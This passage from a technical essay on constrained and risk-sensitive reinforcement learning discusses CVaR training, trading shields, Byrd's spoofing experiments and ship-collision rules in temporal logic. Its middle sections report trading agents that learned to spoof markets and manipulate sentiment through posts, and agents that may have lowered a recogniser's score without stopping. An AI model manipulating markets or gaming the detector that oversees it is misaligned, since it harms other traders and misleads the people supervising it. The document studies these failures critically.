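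The guarantee also depends on knowing how far prices can move. In Hsieh's simulations, the range came from 2,910 days of past returns on a share fund and a bond fund. The program drew every simulated day from the same data, so simulated returns could never fall outside the range, as real ones can. *Learning Stock Trading Policies via Barycenter-Based Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead estimates a cautious return from recent data, by subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from the average, and changes any trade that would break the drawdown limit if that return occurred. After a long calm period, this estimate allows for only small losses, so it offers the least protection against a sudden crash.

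### Training on the worst runs

CVaR needs a different learning method from the ordinary average, because the agent has to know which runs belong to the worst cases. Tamar and colleagues developed a widely used one. At each update, the program

1. runs the current policy N times and records each run's return R,
2. sorts the returns and finds v, the value at risk for the chosen fraction α,
3. keeps only the runs with a return of v or less, and
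4. makes the actions in those runs less likely, in proportion to how far each return fell below v.

In symbols, the program changes the policy's parameters in the direction

(1/αN) · Σ (Rᵢ − v) · ∇ log π(run i)

where the sum covers the runs it kept, and ∇ log π(run i) is the change that would make the actions in run i more likely. Since Rᵢ − v is never positive, the update pushes the policy away from those actions. The subtraction of v is essential. Tamar and colleagues show that without it, the error in the estimated direction can be arbitrarily large.

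With α at 5 per cent, the method learns from only five of every 100 runs and discards the rest. Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, add that the agent never learns from its successes, which slows learning further. Rare losses are as hard to learn from with this method as rare crashes are under a cost limit, because a batch of 100 runs will miss a one-in-1,000 loss about 90 per cent of the time.

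Luo and Delage also describe a failure that matters particularly for bankruptcy. If the worst returns are all equal, Rᵢ − v is zero for every run the program keeps, and the policy doesn't change. This happens to an agent that stakes everything on each flip of the coin. Nearly all its runs end with a balance of zero, so v is also zero and the agent learns nothing from going bankrupt.

Their own method adds a second term to the objective, the average of the values at risk across the whole tail. This average is mathematically the same as CVaR, but a program can learn it step by step from all the runs, including the good ones. In their experiments, it learned considerably faster than the original method. Another option is importance sampling, which generates more bad runs and gives each one less weight. This works well in a simulator, but a trader who learns from historical prices can't generate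 more stock-market crashes.

Training on CVaR doesn't guarantee a better CVaR on new data. In the stock-trading test from *FinRL-DeepSeek* (2025), the CVaR-trained agent had a CVaR of −0.0439, slightly worse than the −0.0394 of an agent trained with ordinary PPO.

### An options desk from 2018 to 2023

In *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning for an Options Market Maker*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran a more careful test with real prices. An option gives its owner the right to buy or sell something at a fixed price. A market maker trades options with clients, holding the options they sell and taking on the obligations of the options they buy. The value of these positions rises or falls with the stock market, so the firm normally buys or sells enough of the underlying index to cancel the effect, a practice called delta hedging.

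The agent decided once a day how much of the standard hedge to hold, from −0.2 to 2 times the full amount. It observed only the index price and the collection's sensitivity to that price. Each episode lasted 40 trading days, new client orders arrived at random, and every trade in the index cost 0.03 per cent. The agent's objective was to maximise the average of the worst 5 per cent of predicted returns. Chen and colleagues trained it five times on S&P 500 data from 1996 to 2017 and tested it on data from January 2018 to August 2023.

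| Market during the episode | CVaR, standard hedge | CVaR, agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Volatile and falling | −201.9 | −184.0 |
| Calm and falling | −67.6 | −64.6 |
| Volatile and rising | −122.5 | −134.6 |
| Calm and rising | −50.9 | −54.7 |
| All episodes | −80.2 | −77.7 |

Overall, the agent reduced the tail loss by 3.1 per cent. It had learned to hedge slightly less than fully, in a way that makes money when the market falls. In exchange, its average profit was 0.65 lower per episode and its tail losses in rising markets were larger. The standard deviation of profits didn't change, so measuring risk by variance would not have revealed the difference.

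Chen and colleagues tuned six fixed rules on the training data. The best of them kept the hedge close to 95 per cent of the full amount. It improved CVaR by 1.3 points, about half the agent's 2.5, and raised the average profit by 0.41.

The training data also mattered. An agent trained in a simulator with constant volatility, and therefore no crashes like the one in 2008, did 1 per cent worse than the standard hedge.

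Even the headline improvement is uncertain. The test used 1,386 starting dates, but the 40-day episodes overlap heavily. The data cover less than six years, which is enough for only about 35 episodes that don't overlap, and the worst 5 per cent of those is fewer than two. When Chen and colleagues allowed for the overlap by resampling the data in blocks of 63 days, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the improvement ran from −2.1 to +8.1 points, so the true effect could be zero. I take the result as a sign that CVaR training can work on real prices, but on this evidence I would not rely on it to keep a firm solvent.

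### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

In the United States, Rule 15c3-5, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2010, requires brokers with direct access to a stock exchange to check orders before sending them, whatever safeguards the trading program itself has. A broker's controls must reject orders that would exceed pre-set credit or capital limits, that exceed suitable limits on price or size, or that look like duplicates (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011).

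On 1 August 2012, one server at Knight Capital, a large US broker, turned 212 small customer orders into millions of orders in 45 minutes, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight had installed new software on its seven other order-routing servers, but a technician had missed this one. Old code on the server was supposed to stop sending orders once it had bought or sold what the customer wanted, but years earlier Knight had moved the function that kept count, so the code kept sending them. Knight lost more than $460 million, which pushed it to the edge of bankruptcy, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013).

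No learning agent was involved, but an agent connected to the same system could have done the same damage. Knight had a cap on the price of orders, but it didn't apply to these 212, and an order at a normal price would have passed it anyway. The danger was the total position, which built up in an account with a $2 million limit. Nobody had linked that limit to a program that could block orders, so staff had to watch a screen that didn't display the limits. Knight ended up with unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion, or roughly $2.5 million a second, so an automatic block would have cut in almost immediately.

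To check the total, the program only has to keep a running sum of earlier orders. Someone still has to choose sensible limits and apply them to every order. *Market Access Rule*, a page of findings from FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, lists firms that set unreasonable capital thresholds or left certain types of order out of their price checks.

### A shield for a trading agent

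In *Safe and Compliant Cross-Market Trade Execution via Constrained RL and Zero-Knowledge Audits*, Borjigin and He (2025) built similar checks into a reinforcement learning system. Their agent has to sell 100,000 shares within one trading day on two simulated exchanges, among more than 1,000 other simulated traders. Selling too fast pushes the price down, and selling too slowly exposes the agent to a fall in the market. Every minute, the agent chooses how many shares to offer on each exchange and the lowest price it will accept.

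Borjigin and He describe the task as a constrained MDP, but their limits apply to every order and not to an expected total:

- Volume: the agent may sell at most 10 per cent of the shares traded on an exchange in that minute.
- Price: it may not offer shares for less than the best current bid minus a small percentage, such as 0.5 per cent.
- Self-trading: it may not trade with itself, because such trades make a share look busier than it is.

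The shield corrects an order instead of rejecting it. Suppose 10,000 shares recently traded in a minute, the best bid is $100, and the agent proposes selling 1,500 shares for at least $98 each. The shield cuts the quantity to 1,000 and raises the minimum price to $99.50. During training, the agent also loses reward in proportion to how far its original order was outside the limits.

After 4,000 simulated days of training, Borjigin and He tested the agent on 100 new days. They measured cost as the shortfall from the price at the start, in basis points (hundredths of a per cent):

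| Strategy | Average cost | Standard deviation | Largest share of a minute's volume | Violations per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent with shield | 2.15 | 1.8 | 9.8% | 0 |
| Agent without shield | 2.05 | 2.5 | 15.3% | 1.7 |
| Fixed schedule, following market volume | 2.45 | 1.6 | 10.0% | 0 |
| Fixed schedule, equal amounts | 2.80 | 1.1 | 10.0% | 0 |
| Sell everything at once | 5.50 | 4.5 | about 100% | 0 |

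The shield cost 0.1 basis points on average, or $100 on an order worth $10 million, and the difference was not statistically significant. Costs varied less from day to day with the shield. Borjigin and He report that the shielded agent had a better CVaR, but give no figure.

The experiment's setup almost guaranteed the zeros in the last column. The agent only sells, so it could not have traded with itself even without a shield. The price limit holds because the shield raises any price that is too low. The shield also enforces the volume limit, but it has to estimate the minute's volume before the minute is over. If trading suddenly dried up, 1,000 shares could turn out to be more than 10 per cent of the volume. This was the only way the experiment could have produced a violation, and it didn't happen, since the most the agent was recorded taking was 9.8 per cent. The last row is inconsistent,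 because a strategy that takes about 100 per cent of the volume breaks a 10 per cent cap.

The experiment shows that the agent could work within these limits at little cost, but it had not learned to follow them on its own. When Borjigin and He switched the shield off in the middle of a day, the agent soon sold about 20 per cent of a busy minute's volume to get a better price. Unlike going bankrupt, breaking this rule saves a little money. In a market with half as many random traders and market makers, the cost was 3.1 basis points with the shield and 3.0 without it. In the normal market, a cap of 5 per cent raised the cost to about 3.5 basis points, while raising the cap from 10 to 50 per cent saved only about 0.3. Borjigin and He did not test a market so quiet that the agent couldn't finish its order within the cap.

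A program can check each of the three rules with a simple comparison before it sends an order. It divides the number of shares by the recent volume and compares the price with the best bid. For an agent that both buys and sells, it would also compare each new order with the firm's open orders. For example, if the firm has an open offer to sell at $100 on one exchange, the program would block a bid of $101 on another.

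None of these comparisons involves the reason for an order. An offer to sell 500 shares slightly above the market price passes all of them, even if the trader intends to cancel it before anyone can buy, an illegal practice called spoofing. Rule 15c3-5 also requires controls "reasonably designed to ensure compliance with all regulatory requirements", but there is no number to compare for a rule about intent.

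## A trading agent that learned to spoof the market

Spoofing works because traders can see each other's orders. A limit order is an offer to buy or sell a number of shares at a stated price. It stays in a public list, the order book, until somebody accepts it or its owner cancels it. The highest offer to buy in the book is the best bid, and the lowest offer to sell is the best ask. A market order trades immediately against the limit orders in the book.

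Many traders take a long queue of bids as a sign that the price is about to rise. Someone who owns shares can exploit this by placing large bids, waiting for others to push up the price, selling, and then cancelling the bids.

Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas, in *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, measure the tilt of the book as

ω = (V_b − V_a) / (V_b + V_a)

where V_b and V_a are the numbers of shares waiting at the best bid and the best ask. If 500 shares are waiting on each side, ω is 0. An extra bid for 2,500 shares raises it to about 0.71, and they call a book buy-heavy once ω passes one third. On Nasdaq in April 2023, market orders to buy Apple shares arrived 0.525 times a second when the book was buy-heavy and 0.060 times a second when it was sell-heavy. The orders were smaller in a buy-heavy book, but traders still bought nearly four times as many shares per second.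 This doesn't prove that a false bid has the same effect, because honest traders also bid more when they have good reason to expect a rise.

### A ban that depends on intent

The U.S. Code's *Prohibited transactions* section bans spoofing in US futures and swaps markets. It defines spoofing as making a bid or offer "with the intent to cancel" it before anyone can trade against it. Other laws, including the Securities Exchange Act, cover shares. According to *Spoofing US Law and Enforcement*, a guide by the law firm King & Spalding, a spoofing case under any of these laws requires proof that the trader intended to cancel.

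The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) enforces the futures ban, and its guidance explains how (CFTC, 2013). The same part of the law forbids buying at a price above the lowest available offer, whatever the trader intended, and a program can check for this by comparing two prices. Spoofing, by contrast, requires some degree of intent "beyond recklessness", so a trader who cancels an order as part of a good-faith attempt to trade hasn't spoofed. But a single instance is enough for a violation, and a partly filled order can still be a spoof.

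The guidance gives four examples: overloading an exchange's quotation system, delaying other people's trades, creating a false appearance of market depth, and moving prices artificially. Industry groups objected that honest trading can look "objectively indistinguishable" from the banned conduct. A firm that needs to hedge a risk may place a larger order than necessary and cancel the rest once it has enough. The CFTC replied that it would judge each case on the market context, the trader's pattern of activity and how much of their orders was filled.

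It is unclear how the ban applies to a learning program. Byrd points out that because the ban doesn't cover reckless trading, an agent that discovers spoofing while maximising profit may not be breaking the law. The traders it misleads lose just as much money whether or not the spoofing is illegal.

### The same eight actions in a different order

Byrd illustrates the problem with two short sequences. Here "buy" and "sell" are market orders, "bid" is a limit order to buy just below the best bid, and "cancel" withdraws one bid.

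| Interpretation | Sequence |
| --- | --- |
| Spoofing | buy, bid, bid, bid, sell, cancel, cancel, cancel |
| Not spoofing | bid, cancel, sell, bid, bid, buy, cancel, cancel |

Both sequences contain one purchase, three bids, one sale and three cancellations. In the spoofing sequence, all three bids are open when the trader sells, so they may have raised the selling price. In the other, the trader has no open bids when selling, and the later bids could only make the trader's own purchase more expensive. A filter that checks one action at a time can't distinguish the two sequences.

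Even the full sequence of orders doesn't prove that a trader was spoofing. A trader could place three honest bids, read bad news about the company, sell immediately and cancel the bids, leaving an identical record. Cartea and colleagues describe another case, in which a market maker places a large order that tilts the order book. This looks like spoofing, but the market maker doesn't intend to cancel the order and would be happy to see it filled, because the tilt makes it easy to trade out of the position again.

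### Training a recogniser

Byrd wanted to find out whether a profit-seeking agent would learn to spoof by itself, and whether training could discourage it. No program can check for spoofing directly, so Byrd needed a recogniser, a model that learns from labelled examples to score how closely behaviour resembles a violation. Byrd used a simulated stock market because public market data is anonymous, which makes it impossible to follow one trader's sequence of orders.

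The market had 1,010 background traders. Five hundred placed random bids and offers around their private valuations of the share. Another 500 bought when the price was below their valuation and sold when it was above. The remaining ten were fast traders that predicted short-term price moves from the order book, so they were the ones a false order could mislead.

Byrd then added a hand-coded spoofer. It bought shares, placed bids slightly below the best bid, and kept moving those bids to stay near the market without being filled. Once other traders had raised the price, it sold its shares and cancelled the bids. It earned an average of about $89,000 a day.

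Byrd divided every trader's record into windows of 20 order actions, which gave 2.6 million examples, 3.2 per cent of them from the spoofer. The recogniser, a neural network written as Θ, takes one window and returns a score between 0 and 1. Byrd held back a fifth of the data for testing. The recogniser missed one spoofing window in that set and wrongly flagged 36 of about 505,000 others.

The task was easier than these figures suggest. Byrd labelled every window from the active spoofer as spoofing, so the network only had to distinguish one program's behaviour from that of a few others. The final version's inputs were whether each action placed or cancelled an order and whether the order was to buy or sell. Adding prices and quantities didn't improve it, and the pattern of placing and cancelling was almost enough on its own.

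In a real market, a recogniser that relies mainly on cancellations might wrongly flag many traders. The background traders Byrd lists do not include market makers, who post offers to buy and sell and keep cancelling and replacing them as prices change. In the Nasdaq data for Apple, between 19 and 40 shares arrived in limit orders for every share in a market order, depending on the tilt of the book, so traders must have cancelled most of their limit orders.

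### What the unguided agents learned

The learning agent used Q-learning. Its state was a set of yes-or-no facts, such as whether it held shares, whether it had open orders and whether selling now would meet its profit target. It had six possible actions:

- buy shares at the market price
- bid for shares slightly below the current price
- sell all its shares
- cancel its open orders
- replace its old bids with new ones
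- do nothing.

The reward was the profit or loss on each sale, minus a small charge for every request to the exchange. Each agent trained for ten simulated days and then traded for another ten. Byrd repeated the experiment ten times.

A restricted version of the agent could only buy, sell or do nothing, while an unrestricted version could take all six actions. Byrd compared them with two fixed policies, one honest and one written to spoof, and with two guided agents that used the recogniser. All amounts are daily averages in dollars.

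| Agent | Profit | Recogniser score | Result for a typical fast trader |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed honest policy | 517 | 0.000 | −1,654 |
| Fixed spoofing policy | 48,627 | 0.842 | −158,853 |
| Restricted agent | 405 | 0.000 | −1,776 |
| Unrestricted agent | 61,764 | 0.755 | −756,587 |
| Guided by reward shaping | 19,987 | 0.072 | −86,130 |
| Guided by action reranking | 21,871 | 0.043 | −83,964 |

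The restricted agent traded safely and lost money on only 5 per cent of days. The unrestricted agent learned to spoof, although nothing in its reward or list of actions referred to spoofing. Its profit of 61,764 is for bids of 2,500 shares, while its score of 0.755 is an average over all the order sizes Byrd tried. With bids of 1,500 shares, it earned 120,997 a day, more than the hand-coded spoofer. The learned agent also occasionally suffered catastrophic losses, which Byrd thinks happened when other traders accepted its false bids.

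The harm was far larger than the agent's profit. If Byrd's figures are averages per trader, the gains and losses across the market balance almost exactly, and the ten fast traders together lost about $7 million a day to everyone else. The agent kept less than 1 per cent of that. Nearly all the rest went to the 1,000 slower traders, whom the fast traders would normally have exploited.

A theoretical result suggests that this behavior can arise outside one particular simulator. Cartea and colleagues studied a market maker that has no action for spoofing and tries to earn money without holding too many shares. They worked out the best possible policy, so their results apply to any learning algorithm that finds it. For every Nasdaq stock they examined, the best policy included spoofing over some range of attitudes to risk. This result assumes that a large order can shift the balance of buy and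 sell orders in the book and change how others trade. They also found that spoofing becomes less attractive as the gap between the best bid and the best ask narrows.

### Using the recogniser as a guide

Byrd tried two ways of steering the agent away from spoofing. Reward shaping reduces the reward for a profitable sale according to the recogniser's score for the last 20 actions:

r′ = r × [1 − Θ(last 20 actions)]

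If the agent makes $1,000 on a sale and the score is 0.9, its reward is only 100. But the penalty never makes the reward for spoofing negative, and a very large profit can still be attractive even after being reduced. A profit of 61,764 would be reduced to less than the restricted agent's 405 only if the score were above about 0.993.

Action reranking leaves the reward alone and changes how the agent chooses. Without guidance, the agent picks each action with a probability that rises with its estimated value Q. With guidance, the program adds each possible action to the last 19, asks the recogniser to score the result, and shrinks the estimated value accordingly:

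P(a) = exp(Q(a) · [1 − Θ(a)]) / Σ exp(Q(j) · [1 − Θ(j)])

where Θ(a) is the score if the agent takes action a next, and the sum covers all the possible actions j.

Suppose another bid has an estimated value of 2 and a score of 0.9, while doing nothing has a value of 1 and a score of 0. The guidance cuts the value of the bid from 2 to 0.2, and the chance of choosing it falls from 73 to 31 per cent. The program can still choose the bid, whereas a shield would block it.

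The formula also has the side effect of making an agent more likely to choose a suspicious action that it expects to lose money on, because shrinking a negative value towards zero raises it. If the bid in the example had an estimated value of −2, the guidance would raise the chance of the agent choosing it from 5 to 23 per cent.

With either kind of guidance, the agent's average score fell by at least 90 per cent and its catastrophic losses disappeared, yet it still earned about 50 times as much as the restricted agent. It earned roughly a third of what the unrestricted agent earned with an order size of 2,500 shares, or about a sixth of what that agent earned with its most profitable order size.

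### Less manipulation, or just a lower score?

The recogniser guided the agent during training, and its score was then the main evidence that the training had worked. An agent can lower that score by giving up spoofing, or by finding a profitable pattern that looks less like the hand-coded spoofer. Byrd acknowledges this dependence on the recogniser and stipulates that "spoofing" in this work means a high score. *The Agentic Regulator* (Kurshan, Balch and Byrd, 2025), a later paper on supervising AI in finance, claims that guidance reduced "the appearance of such behaviors", which accurately describes the evidence.

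Judging by the other traders' results, however, the reranked agent looks like a spoofer working on a smaller scale. A typical fast trader lost about $84,000 a day with the reranked agent in the market, compared with about $1,800 with the restricted agent. The fastest trader, which Byrd lists separately, made about $2,000 a day alongside the honest policy but lost about $12,000 alongside the reranked agent and $15,000 alongside the fixed spoofing policy.

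An innocent explanation is also possible. A large bid tilts the order book even if the trader fully intends to buy, so an honest agent that placed such bids might also cost the fast traders money. Neither of Byrd's honest agents ever placed a bid below the market price, so we can't tell how much money that would be or separate the two explanations.

An average score of 0.043 is also hard to interpret. If the recogniser mostly gives scores close to 0 or 1, this average means about one window in 23 still looks like spoofing, and the CFTC needs only a single instance.

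Several further tests would help:

- Byrd could score the agent with a second recogniser, trained on different spoofers and kept out of the agent's training.
- Byrd could repeat each simulated day with the same random events, but hide from the other traders every bid that the agent later cancelled. If the profit disappeared, it came from misleading them.
- An honest control agent could place bids of the same size and leave them open long enough to trade.

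A fourth option is to estimate how much an order will move the price. In *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks*, Fabre and Challet (2025) trained a network on cryptocurrency data to predict price movements from the size of new orders and their distance from the best price. Byrd's recogniser used neither size nor distance.

The recogniser could also keep learning. Kurshan and colleagues describe an experiment by Wang and Wellman in which one network learned to spoof while another learned to detect spoofing. The spoofing network at first disguised its orders as ordinary market making, but as the detector improved, it eventually had to trade honestly to avoid detection. A fixed recogniser like Byrd's can't improve in response to an agent's disguises.

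### Why the standard methods fit badly

Byrd argues that established safe-learning methods work well when the agent has to avoid consequences that a program can measure immediately. They are not well suited to failures that are

- hard to define, hard to detect during training, or outwardly similar to the behaviour the designer wants
- the result of a sequence of actions that are each acceptable
- separate from the agent's main task.

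Breaking a financial regulation can meet all three conditions. The difficulty of defining the failure seems to matter most, because the standard methods can handle the other two. The shield for the hot-water tank enforced a rule about sequences by adding recent valve movements to the state. The cost limit made the simulated robots drive through hazards less often, even though doing so let them finish sooner. But in both cases, an engineer could write down exactly what the agent must not do.

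A crash-style penalty needs an event to trigger it, and for spoofing the obvious candidate is a fine. Cartea, Jaimungal and Wang (2020), in *Spoofing and Price Manipulation in Order-Driven Markets*, modelled an investor who weighs the profit from spoofing against the expected fine, and found that the investor spoofs less as the fine increases. Their investor knows about the fine from the start, but a learning agent has to experience it to learn from it, and Byrd's agent trained for only ten days.

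Even with years of training, the fine might have little effect. If an agent discounts rewards by 1 per cent per trading day, a $10 million fine that arrives three years later is worth about $5,300 today. Detection is also uncertain because the vast number of changes to the order book camouflages spoofing, as Cartea, Jaimungal and Wang note. If the authorities punished one day of spoofing in 100, even an immediate fine would have to exceed $6 million to outweigh the unrestricted agent's extra profit of about $61,000 a day. Fines can be this large. Byrd reports that the CFTC resolved 16 spoofing cases in 2020, one of them for $920 million. But to learn from such a fine, the agent would have to receive it during training and link it to the orders that caused it, out of the many it had placed.

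A cost limit needs a quantity that the program can add up. Cancelled orders are easy to count, but using that count as the cost would penalise market makers and others who cancel in good faith. The designer could use the recogniser's score instead. The learning algorithm would then keep the average score within the limit, but this would restrain spoofing only to the extent that the score measures it. The limit is also hard to choose. Any limit above zero permits some conduct that looks like spoofing, even though a single instance can be illegal, and a limit of zero would block honest trades whenever the recogniser's score was ambiguous.

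A shield needs a list of unsafe states, and here each state would have to include the agent's recent orders. With two kinds of action and two directions, there are about 1.1 trillion possible histories of 20 actions, though a simpler summary might be enough. The larger problem is deciding which histories to forbid and which action to block. In Byrd's spoofing sequence, the bids are legal when the agent places them. Blocking the sale could trap an honest trader in a falling market, and blocking the cancellations could force the trader to buy unwanted shares. Engineers could write a stricter rule in temporal logic, such as "never sell while your own bids are open", but it would also ban some honest trading.

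**Conditional value at risk** can discourage spoofing only if the harm appears among the agent's own worst results. To some extent it does, since the unrestricted agent's false bids seem to have caused its rare disasters. An agent that tried to improve its worst 5 per cent of days might therefore spoof less. This is consistent with theory, since Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas find that a market maker spoofs more often as it becomes more tolerant of the risk of holding shares. But the agent could also reduce its risk by making its false bids less likely to trade, and continue to spoof. The fast traders' losses never enter its return, so no measure of the agent's own risk includes them.

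### Would it be enough to remove an action?

Defenders of the standard methods can reasonably reply that a designer worried about spoofing could prevent the agent from placing or canceling bids. Byrd's restricted agent could do neither, and its score was practically zero. The designer could instead penalize a warning sign that a program can measure, such as selling while large bids are open. The rule wouldn't have to match the legal definition of spoofing as long as it covered all spoofing, even if it also covered some honest trading.

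This works for the kind of spoofing Byrd studied, and a firm that can earn what it needs with simple purchases and sales should probably choose it. But it also prevents some legitimate trading. A trader who can't cancel a bid may have to buy at the old price after bad news, and a market maker could hardly operate. The CFTC's guidance protects good-faith cancellations for this reason.

Byrd's experiment doesn't measure how much legitimate profit the restricted agent gave up. It earned 405 a day and the reranked agent earned 21,871, but some or most of the difference may have come from manipulation that the recogniser missed. A fair estimate would need an agent that uses bids and cancellations honestly. *TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tested order checks on trading agents in simulation. It found that an absence of alerts doesn't establish compliance, and that one model lost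 about 15 per cent of its legitimate trades because of the checks.

Taking away cancellations also leaves other ways to manipulate a market. Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, studied an agent that had no limit orders to cancel. It could only buy and sell, and it had to finish with no shares. In their simulated market, a trade of size v moves the price permanently by

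θ · |v|^0.1

upwards for a purchase and downwards for a sale. Because the exponent is so small, many small trades move the price much further than one large one. Buying one share at a time in 20 steps raises the price by 20θ. Selling all 20 shares at once lowers it by only about 1.35θ. A trader can therefore profit by pushing the price up gradually and then selling everything, provided that trading costs are low enough.

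The agent learned this pattern in 500 practice episodes. It bought for 20 steps and sold at the end, without any information about the formula. Tsaknaki and colleagues compared it with a conventional method that knew the form of the formula but had to estimate its numbers from data. They tested both at three levels of volatility, which is the amount of random movement in the price:

| Volatility | Learning agent | Conventional method, 500 samples | Conventional method, 5,000 samples |
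| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0168 | no reliable profit | loss | loss |
| 0.0030 | 0.0005 | −0.2562 | 0.0001 |
| 0.0020 | 0.0005 | −0.1071 | 0.0013 |

At medium volatility, the learning agent did better than the conventional method, even when that method had ten times as much data. At low volatility, the conventional method did better if it had the larger sample.

The agent made no statistically reliable profit at the highest volatility, which is the level that Tsaknaki and colleagues based on real Microsoft prices. Their reward formula also favoured buying at every step, and the rule about finishing with no shares forced the final sale. When they reversed the sign of the price term, the agent learned to sell first. The set-up therefore supplied part of the strategy that the agent appeared to discover. Still, the experiment shows that a ban on cancelling orders would not prevent this kind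 of manipulation, and a recogniser that relies on cancellations would not detect it. Tsaknaki and colleagues recommend building explicit no-manipulation constraints into the learning process.

An agent may not even need to trade differently to manipulate a market. *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (Byrd, 2025) describes an agent that chose how many shares to buy or sell and how positive or negative its next social media post should be. A language model wrote the post, and a second trader read it along with other posts before deciding what to do. The agent's only reward was the percentage change in the value of its portfolio.

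When its posts reached the other trader, the agent's average daily profit rose by 50 per cent, from about $533 to $803, with gains on seven of the nine securities tested. Byrd concludes that it had learned to influence the other trader through its posts. The evidence is weaker than for spoofing. The results come from the same periods the agent had trained on, and its profits varied by thousands of dollars from day to day. The other trader lost only about $2.50 a day more than before, so most of the extra profit must have come from somewhere else. If the agent was manipulating the market, the deception was in the text of its posts. A recogniser trained on orders would have had no access to that text, and Byrd accepted in 2022 that guidance can inhibit only the behaviour its recogniser recognises.

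## Ships and cars: writing traffic rules for a machine

Defenders of the standard methods also argue, against Byrd, that a shield or a cost limit can enforce any rule once somebody has written it precisely. Traffic law is a fair test of this claim because the rules are public and many of them govern what a vehicle does over several minutes.

Ships follow the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea (COLREGS). Lercher, Mahesh and colleagues (2026) note in *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* that an international safety code that regulators adopted in 2026 requires autonomous ships to obey these rules too.

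### One crossing rule, from law to formula

Rule 15 of the COLREGS applies when two power-driven vessels are crossing and might collide. The vessel with the other on its starboard (right-hand) side must keep out of the way and, if circumstances allow, avoid crossing ahead of it. The other vessel must hold its course and speed, so that its movements are easy to predict.

A program needs to know what counts as crossing, how soon the ship must act and how far it must turn. Krasowski and Althoff (2024), in *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea*, supply the answers in temporal logic, which adds a few operators about time to the ordinary "and", "not" and "if". "Always", written G, means that a statement holds at every future moment. "Eventually", written F, means that it holds at one future moment or more. "A until B" means that A holds until B becomes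 true. With their numbers filled in, the crossing rule is

G ( lasting crossing → F[0, 130 s] starboard turn ∧ F[60 s, 200 s] clear )

The arrow means "if … then", ∧ means "and", and the brackets after F give the period in which the event has to happen. The three conditions have exact definitions:

- Lasting crossing: the other ship is between 5 and 112.5 degrees to the right of the bow and heading left, and the two would pass too close within 420 seconds if neither changed course or speed. This situation has to last 60 seconds, the time Krasowski and Althoff allow a human operator to decide that it will persist.
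- Starboard turn: the ship has turned at least 20 degrees to the right since the encounter began.
- Clear: the two ships are no longer on a collision course.

This formula is already an interpretation of the law, because Rule 15 doesn't prescribe a turn. A ship that slowed down in good time could obey the rule and still violate the formula. The formula also leaves out the duty not to cross ahead of the other ship, although a right turn normally takes the ship behind it.

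### Giving the agent a memory

The ships' current positions don't show whether the agent is obeying this rule. A ship that hasn't turned is still within the rule after 100 seconds but has broken it after 140. A monitor is a small program that tracks events and stores only what the rule depends on. Here it needs a clock, the ship's heading when the encounter began, and a record of which duties the ship has already met.

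| Time since the encounter began | What the monitor checks | If the answer is no |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First 60 s | Is the crossing still going on? | No duty arises |
| By 130 s | Has the ship turned 20 degrees to starboard? | Violation |
| Between 60 and 200 s | Has the ship been clear at any moment? | Violation at 200 s |

An agent can use the monitor's memory if it becomes part of the state. Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening (2020), in *Cautious Reinforcement Learning with Logical Constraints*, describe the standard construction, called a product MDP. Each state is a pair (s, q), where s describes the world and q is the state of the monitor. After an action, the world moves to s′ with its usual probability, and the monitor moves to

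q′ = δ(q, L(s′))

where L(s′) lists the relevant facts in the new state, such as "on a collision course", and δ is the monitor's update rule. The next pair depends only on the current pair and the action, so the Markov condition holds again. The agent doesn't need to know the transition probabilities, because the monitor can simply run alongside it as it learns.

A violation is now a state like any other. A method with a cost limit can add a cost of 1 whenever the monitor enters that state, so the expected total cost is the expected number of violations. A shield can work backwards from the state, as the drone's shield did from the buildings. In Krasowski and Althoff's simulation, the fastest ordinary turn is about one degree per second and the agent decides every ten seconds. A shield has to force the turn by 110 seconds, because a ship that starts later can't complete it by 130 seconds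 with an ordinary turn.

This answers Byrd's objection about sequences of individually acceptable actions. To check the rule "never sell while your own bids are open", for example, a monitor only has to count the open bids.

Krasowski and Althoff's monitor has six states: one for open water, one for each of the three situations in which the ship must give way, one for holding course, and one for emergencies. In open water the agent may choose any ordinary action. When it has to give way, the program simulates possible turns up to 200 seconds ahead, assuming the other ship holds its course, and allows only those that end clear of that ship. If the other ship could reach the agent's path within three minutes by any manoeuvre it can make, an emergency controller takes over.

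### A container ship in crossing traffic

Krasowski and Althoff tested the method on a simulated 175-metre container ship that had to reach a target about 4.5 kilometres away while meeting one other ship. They generated 2,000 dangerous encounters and used 70 per cent for training and the rest for testing. One kind of agent received rewards for progress and a penalty for collisions. A second also received a reward for following the COLREGS. A third had this reward too, but could choose only actions that the program had checked. They trained ten agents of each kind for three million steps.

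| Agent | Check on its actions | Reached the target | Collided | Violations per trip |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No rule reward | none | 86.8% | 3.13% | 2.65 |
| Rule reward | none | 90.7% | 2.85% | 2.24 |
| No rule reward | added after training | 44.0% | 0% | 0 |
| Rule reward | added after training | 47.6% | 0% | 0 |
| Rule reward | during training and testing | 86.3% | 0% | 0 |

Rewarding the agent for obeying the rules barely reduced the number of violations. That number can make the problem look worse than it is, because a ship that should hold its course adds a violation at every step on which it doesn't. The collision count isn't inflated in this way, and it fell to zero with the check. Agents trained with the check reached the target only 4.4 percentage points less often than the best unchecked agents. When the check was added only after training, agents reached the target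 about half as often as before, probably because it led them into situations they had rarely practised.

Krasowski and Althoff then tested the agents on 49 close encounters from a month of recorded traffic off the US coast. Agents trained with the check reached the target in 78.2 per cent of these trips, compared with 84.7 per cent for the unchecked agents with the rule reward. The safety benefit is harder to measure here because the unchecked agents had only two collisions in 490 trips (0.41 per cent).

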